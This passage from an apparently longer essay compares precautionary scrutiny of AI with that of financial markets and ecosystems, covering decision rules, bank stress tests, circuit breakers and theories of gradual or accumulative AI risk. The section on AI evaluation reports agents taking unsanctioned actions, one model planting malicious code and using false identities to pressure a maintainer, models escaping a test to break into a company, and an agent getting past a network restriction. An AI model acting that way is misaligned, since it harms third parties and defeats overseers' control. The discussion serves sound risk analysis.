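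One of Stewart's results derives a contradiction from only two conditions. Suppose two policies each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. One also has a 70% chance of a large benefit and a 29% chance of a small one, while the other has those two chances reversed. It seems reasonable to choose the policy that is more likely to bring the large benefit. But Stewart's version of precaution treats both policies as acceptable, because they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. Stewart acknowledges that a defender of precaution can avoid this contradiction by applying the principle only when the chances of catastrophe differ. His other result is harder to avoid because it doesn't rely on how the principle treats equal chances of catastrophe.

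The dispute does little to weaken the parity argument. Peterson accepts that the precautionary principle may guide what people believe or limit which decision rules they use, so he can still accept that it supports scrutiny. Boyer-Kassem's reply may even help people who want stricter rules for AI. They can accept ordinary trade-offs between a market crash and the benefits of trading, yet deny that any benefit could offset extinction. They would be applying one view of value to both cases, provided they also applied it to any market failure that could cause extinction.

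### Changing one payoff

With the original payoffs, expected value favours slowing AI and adding circuit breakers to markets if the hazards are likely enough. Maximin and minimax regret favour the same measures, and both measures are consistent precautions under Steel's principle with a limit of 120 points. People can therefore apply one standard to AI and markets and still choose different measures, because a market modification with little downside prevents most of the damage, whereas making AI safer requires a delay with a larger downside.

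This agreement depends on the payoffs. If the AI catastrophe were a thousand times worse, at −1,000,000, maximin and minimax regret would still favour slowing. Under expected value, the probability needed to justify slowing would fall from 4.3% to 0.004%, or one in 25,000.

Now suppose that the catastrophe stays at −1,000 but slowing down hardly helps, perhaps because rival companies continue at full speed. The payoff for slowing when the hazard is real changes from −100 to −980, and everything else stays the same. The rules then disagree:

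- **Expected value:** slowing is better only if the hazard has a probability above two in three.
- **Maximin:** slowing is still better, because −980 is slightly better than −1,000. Under Gardiner's conditions the rule no longer applies, because slowing does not guarantee an acceptable minimum.
- **Minimax regret:** proceeding is better, with a largest regret of 20 compared with 40 for slowing.
- **Proportionality:** slowing fails the consistency test, because it could lose far more than 120 points. Supporters of precaution would have to look for another measure, such as an agreement between all the companies.

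People who accept the same rule may therefore disagree about slowing AI because they disagree about whether a slowdown would work. If a slowdown gave a less careful company the lead and reduced the payoff further, to −1,020, proceeding would be better whether or not the hazard was real, so even maximin would favour proceeding.

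## Equal scrutiny in practice, and AI inside existing systems

Markets and ecosystems get more scrutiny than people who make the parity argument often assume. Large banks get more regular scrutiny than AI companies do. Scientists study ecosystems closely, but they have little power to act on what they find.

### Who examines each system

| System | Who examines it | How often | What the examiner can stop |
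|---|---|---|---|
| Large American banks | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank | Every year or every two years | Can make a bank hold more capital, which leaves less for dividends |
| American share trading | Exchanges, using automatic rules | Continuously while markets are open | All trading, for 15 minutes or the rest of the day |
| The world's biodiversity | IPBES, an intergovernmental science body | Global assessment in 2019, next due in 2028 | Nothing |
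| Fish stocks in the north-east Atlantic | ICES, an intergovernmental marine science body | Every year for most major stocks | Nothing; governments set the catch limits |
| AI models on the European Union (EU) market | The European Commission | No fixed schedule | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
| AI models before release | The developer and any outsiders it admits | Usually before a major release | Outsiders can stop nothing |

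In a stress test, the Federal Reserve calculates how banks would fare in an imagined recession. In the 2026 test, house prices fell by 30%, commercial property prices fell by 39%, and unemployment rose to 10%. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the 32 banks would have lost a combined total of more than $708 billion, but all would have stayed above the minimum capital requirement. The Federal Reserve uses its own models but relies on data that the banks supply.

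The Miami Herald explains that a bank's stress test result normally determines its "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold against losses. The 2026 results had no such effect because the Federal Reserve left the existing requirements in place until 2027, when it will use models that take account of public comments. It has also proposed averaging results over two years so that requirements change less from year to year. In 2026, then, the Federal Reserve scrutinized banks without attaching a precautionary measure to the results. The test also examined a severe version of a familiar kind of recession, which reveals little about an unprecedented failure such as a lasting breakdown of payments.

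Circuit breakers halt trading without relying on anyone's judgement. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% they close until the next day. Falls of 7% triggered the first halt four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. A similar rule worked less well in China in January 2016. It paused trading at a 5% fall and ended it for the day at 7%. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and on 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days.

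For ecosystems, the people who examine the danger are separate from those who can act, and more research would not solve this problem. The 2019 IPBES assessment estimated that about a million species were at risk of extinction, but IPBES has no power to protect them. ICES recommends catch limits to governments, which have often set higher ones.

Outside evaluators have found serious problems with AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an Anthropic model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute deliberately tested the agents with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not measure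 how often such actions would happen in ordinary use.

Testing an AI system can itself cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped onto the internet and broken into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A bank stress test is a calculation, so it cannot bankrupt a bank, but evaluators have to run an AI system to find out what it does. More scrutiny of AI therefore requires stronger containment as well as more evaluators.

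The European Commission has the strongest formal powers over advanced AI. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models by demanding information, fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or ordering it to restrict or withdraw a model. But these rules mainly cover models on the market, and an intelligence explosion could begin with models that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 add outside checks, though auditors ordinarily report problems and leave others to act on them. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

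So far, the companies themselves have decided when to halt work. The Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got past a network restriction. OpenAI also decides when the pause ends, whereas regulators normally set the capital requirement for a bank that fails a stress test.

### Comparing catastrophes side by side

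In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of risks that could set back civilisation or end humanity. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried it out at the research organisation RAND. Their report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, compares six hazards by their consequences, likelihood and the quality of the evidence.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
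| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Below 1% | Good near-term forecasts, much less certain later ones |
| Pandemic | Natural pandemics expected to increase | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for engineered ones |
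| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions occur, unclear when or with what global effects |

Nuclear war is much better studied than AI risk, but there is still no agreed probability for it. AI differs in that there is little evidence about its consequences as well as its likelihood. Willis and colleagues also see AI partly as a factor that worsens other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics.

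Financial markets are not on the list, and ecosystems appear only as something that other hazards damage. The government agencies that commissioned the assessment had asked for these six hazards, so the omissions don't show that markets or ecosystems are safe. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids and AI in military decision-making, according to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025). Some comparisons therefore include ecosystems alongside AI. Neither list includes a worldwide financial collapse, which gives the parity argument some support.

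### Where more study is worth most

Willis and colleagues recommend a larger, coordinated research programme to reduce uncertainty about all such risks, but they do not recommend spending the same amount on each. An hour of study is usually more useful where people know less, more is at stake and fewer people are already looking, because the first researchers tend to find the most obvious problems.

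A simple model shows how one standard can lead to unequal spending. Let *s* measure how much is at stake and how far study could reduce people's ignorance, and let *n* be the number of analysts already at work. If the total value of their work grows as *s* ln *n*, the next analyst adds about

*s*/*n*.

The same rule can favour either system, depending on how many analysts already study each one. Suppose AI has an *s* of 3 and 10 analysts, while markets have an *s* of 1 and 60 analysts. The next analyst would add 0.3 in AI and about 0.017 in markets, an 18-fold difference. If a government hires 30 more analysts, it should assign all of them to AI, where even the last would add more than four times as much as in markets. But if AI already had 200 analysts, the next one would add only 0.015 there and should go to markets.

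These numbers are invented, and real values of *s* are hard to estimate. Uncertainty about a risk makes studying it more valuable only if study can reduce that uncertainty. Garfinkel's worry about risks that are hard to analyse applies here, since many more essays on superintelligence might leave everyone as uncertain as before. Tests of existing models, or measurements of how much AI speeds up research, are more likely to change someone's mind.

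Research also has little value if nobody will act on the results. Where governments already ignore advice on how much fish to catch, a more precise estimate of the stock may do less good than an inspector at the harbour. In finance, the rule would favour studying how AI systems trade with one another over building another model of an ordinary recession, because supervisors already have many such models.

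### The argument from international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They start from the claim that AI might cause human extinction, with a probability that nobody can state exactly but that most people accept is above zero. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and now extends beyond the environment to any threat to humanity's existence. Human rights law also requires states to take active steps to protect the right to life. Together, these duties would forbid governments to wait for scientific certainty before regulating AI.

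The legal status of the precautionary principle is the weakest part of this argument. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel declined to decide whether it was already a general principle of law. In 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Both cases concerned environmental or health risks, not AI.

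A probability above zero is also too low a threshold, since almost any activity would meet it. The paper cites stronger evidence from a 2022 survey, in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A court could treat this as a reason for a duty to investigate, although such a war might not cause extinction and the survey records opinions rather than measurements of the risk.

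If the argument succeeds, it also supports much of the parity argument. A state with a duty to protect life from uncertain threats would have to consider the collapse of a food supply. That case is easier to make than the one for AI because the principle has environmental origins. The duty would also cover a financial breakdown that threatened access to food or medicine. Governments would still have to choose between audits, limits on research and other measures.

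### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, would rather make society resilient than restrict AI development. A resilient society can absorb a failure and recover from it. For example, software companies can fix security flaws before attackers use AI to find them, and hospitals can prepare for an epidemic whether or not AI helped someone cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that limiting powerful AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those companies' security.

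Their approach does not require knowing how likely an intelligence explosion is. It also suits markets and ecosystems, which people cannot simply stop. Banks with more capital can survive many kinds of shock, and a large fish stock can better withstand a warm year or a bad catch estimate.

Resilience helps much less if the loss is permanent. Willis and colleagues list ways to respond to and recover from each of the other five hazards. For AI, they call this category "not applicable" because how a catastrophe might happen and what would follow are too uncertain. They still list restrictions for AI, including a pause in development until safety protocols exist. A government could reasonably prefer resilience for AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks and restriction for experiments that might lead to a permanent loss of control.

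### AI in financial markets

Banks and investors use AI to assess loans, manage risks and trade, so AI and markets are becoming harder to compare as separate systems. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) examine the consequences in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole.

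They compare features of AI with five familiar sources of financial crises:

- liquidity mismatches, as when a bank owes money on demand but has lent it out for years
- common exposures, where many firms own the same assets
- interconnectedness between firms
- a lack of substitutes for an essential service
- borrowing that magnifies gains and losses.

The difficulty of monitoring AI systems makes all five problems worse. The small number of AI providers and the similarity between their models each affect four. If many banks rely on one model to value mortgages, a flaw in it can make them all misjudge the same loans at once. A model trained on past data may also underestimate rare disasters.

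Brunnermeier gives an example of how such a failure might develop. During several decades of falling interest rates, a trading system could make money by holding long-term bonds, which rise in price when rates fall. The system might learn simply to hold those bonds, although its developers wanted it to earn good returns for the risk it took. When rates rose, it would continue to pursue the wrong goal skilfully. Its record up to that point would look excellent, much as the American economy did before 2008.

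He thinks the deeper problem is "asymmetric understanding", in which AI systems can predict how people will respond but people cannot predict the systems. He illustrates this with a move by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which expert commentators took for a mistake and understood only later. If traders could not tell why AI systems were selling, they would be reluctant to buy, leaving fewer buyers to stop a fall in prices.

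Cecchetti and colleagues are less worried about existing safeguards. They think current rules are probably sufficient if regulators adjust them, for example by raising capital requirements and using circuit breakers more widely. They based this judgement on AI as it stood in autumn 2025 and warned that later developments might require a new approach. They also noted that financial supervisors have no authority over companies that develop AI. A supervisor can therefore ask how a bank uses a model but cannot make the developer redesign it.

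Brunnermeier doubts that circuit breakers would work as well against AI. An AI trader could learn to set off a halt to shut out its rivals, or take a position that profits when trading resumes. Cecchetti and colleagues recognise a related danger, that prices can become more volatile as they approach the limit that triggers a halt. They therefore disagree with Brunnermeier mainly about whether regulators can design halts that AI systems would not learn to exploit.

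A switch that turned off all AI trading could be even more disruptive. Programs supply most of the offers to buy and sell, so shutting them down would leave other traders with few partners and could interrupt trades that protect firms from losses. Requiring a person to approve large trades also has drawbacks. People can't judge trades they don't understand. Requiring approval only rarely also lets the system act unchecked, while requiring it constantly leads people to approve trades without looking.

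Brunnermeier therefore proposes separate markets, one for fast AI trading and another for slower, simpler orders. If AI trading failed, people could keep trading in the slower market. The proposal resembles May's division of a model community into separate groups. However, each market would have fewer buyers and sellers in normal times, and the slower market would need enough regular business to keep human traders in practice.

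He would add a scenario to bank stress tests in which a widely used AI model fails, falls under an attacker's control or suddenly becomes unavailable. Supervisors would check whether banks could switch to another model or an older version and keep essential services running. The test would examine a market danger and an AI danger together, so it would be hard to classify as scrutiny of one system or the other.

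Brunnermeier describes his proposals as speculative preparation for an extreme case and expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the dangers. The evidence on how AI traders behave is mixed. In research he cites, simple learning programs coordinated more than large language models, which behaved variably and unpredictably. If that holds in real markets, the risk that every system will sell at once depends on which kind of AI firms use.

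### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future without an intelligence explosion or an AI system trying to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions can keep functioning with less reason to serve human needs.

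If a government got most of its income from taxes on automated companies and used AI to run its offices and police, a general strike would no longer threaten it, and it could put down protests without relying on officers who might refuse. It would resemble some oil-rich states, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because the money comes from oil. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it faster in others. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to lobby for weaker labour laws, while AI-written news and entertainment persuaded people that the change was good for them.

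This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. A company that kept human managers might lose customers to a cheaper rival, and a country that limited automation might fall behind its neighbours. Each decision to automate could be sensible for the people making it, even if nearly everyone would have preferred a different result.

Strong institutions can protect people who are not economically necessary. A critic can point out that pensioners keep influence by voting and owning shares, and that Norway has remained democratic with a great deal of oil money. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners rely on courts and governments that still need the rest of the population. Neither example shows what would happen if hardly anyone were economically necessary.

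Another objection is that AI systems that faithfully served their users would warn them and help them resist. This would be an advantage over earlier economic changes, when few people could afford expert advice, but it would not remove the pressure of competition. A faithful adviser might tell a factory owner that automation was bad for society but that the factory would close without it.

The slow pace gives people time to correct mistakes, but they have to notice them first. Rising incomes could hide a loss of political influence, much as good catches hid the decline of the Newfoundland cod. Governments would need to measure that influence directly, for example by recording which public decisions a person can still understand, challenge and reverse.

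### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden event with overwhelming consequences, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. An accumulative risk builds through smaller harms that weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. In her main example, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights reinforce one another over several years.

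Kasirzadeh's argument depends on how these harms combine. Suppose a healthy society has a 0.1% chance of collapse each year, or about 3% over 30 years. One harm that doubles the yearly chance raises the 30-year figure to only about 6%. If five harms each double the yearly chance, it reaches 3.2%, and the 30-year figure reaches 62%. But if each harm instead adds 0.1 percentage points, the yearly chance is 0.6% and the 30-year figure is about 17%. Each harm looks modest on its own in both cases, so researchers can only tell the cases apart by studying how the harms interact.

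There is good evidence for several of the individual harms, since people already use AI for fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. The final collapse is speculative, as it is in Manheim's fragile world. Societies have recovered from long periods of censorship and economic disorder, so anyone who argues that a collapse would be permanent has to explain why people could not recover this time.

The category may also be too broad. Corruption, poor schools and neglected power grids weaken societies too, and if anything that makes collapse more likely counts as an existential risk, the label no longer helps people choose what to work on. Kasirzadeh's idea is more useful as a way to find particular combinations of harms, such as a cyberattack on payments when banks no longer have staff who can work without AI.

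The distinction affects where people should look for AI risk. Auditors in AI laboratories might detect a system capable of escaping control, but the signs of accumulative risk would mostly appear in failed payments, court backlogs and elections that voters no longer trust. Bank supervisors and election officials would therefore be scrutinising AI risk even if they never tested a model.
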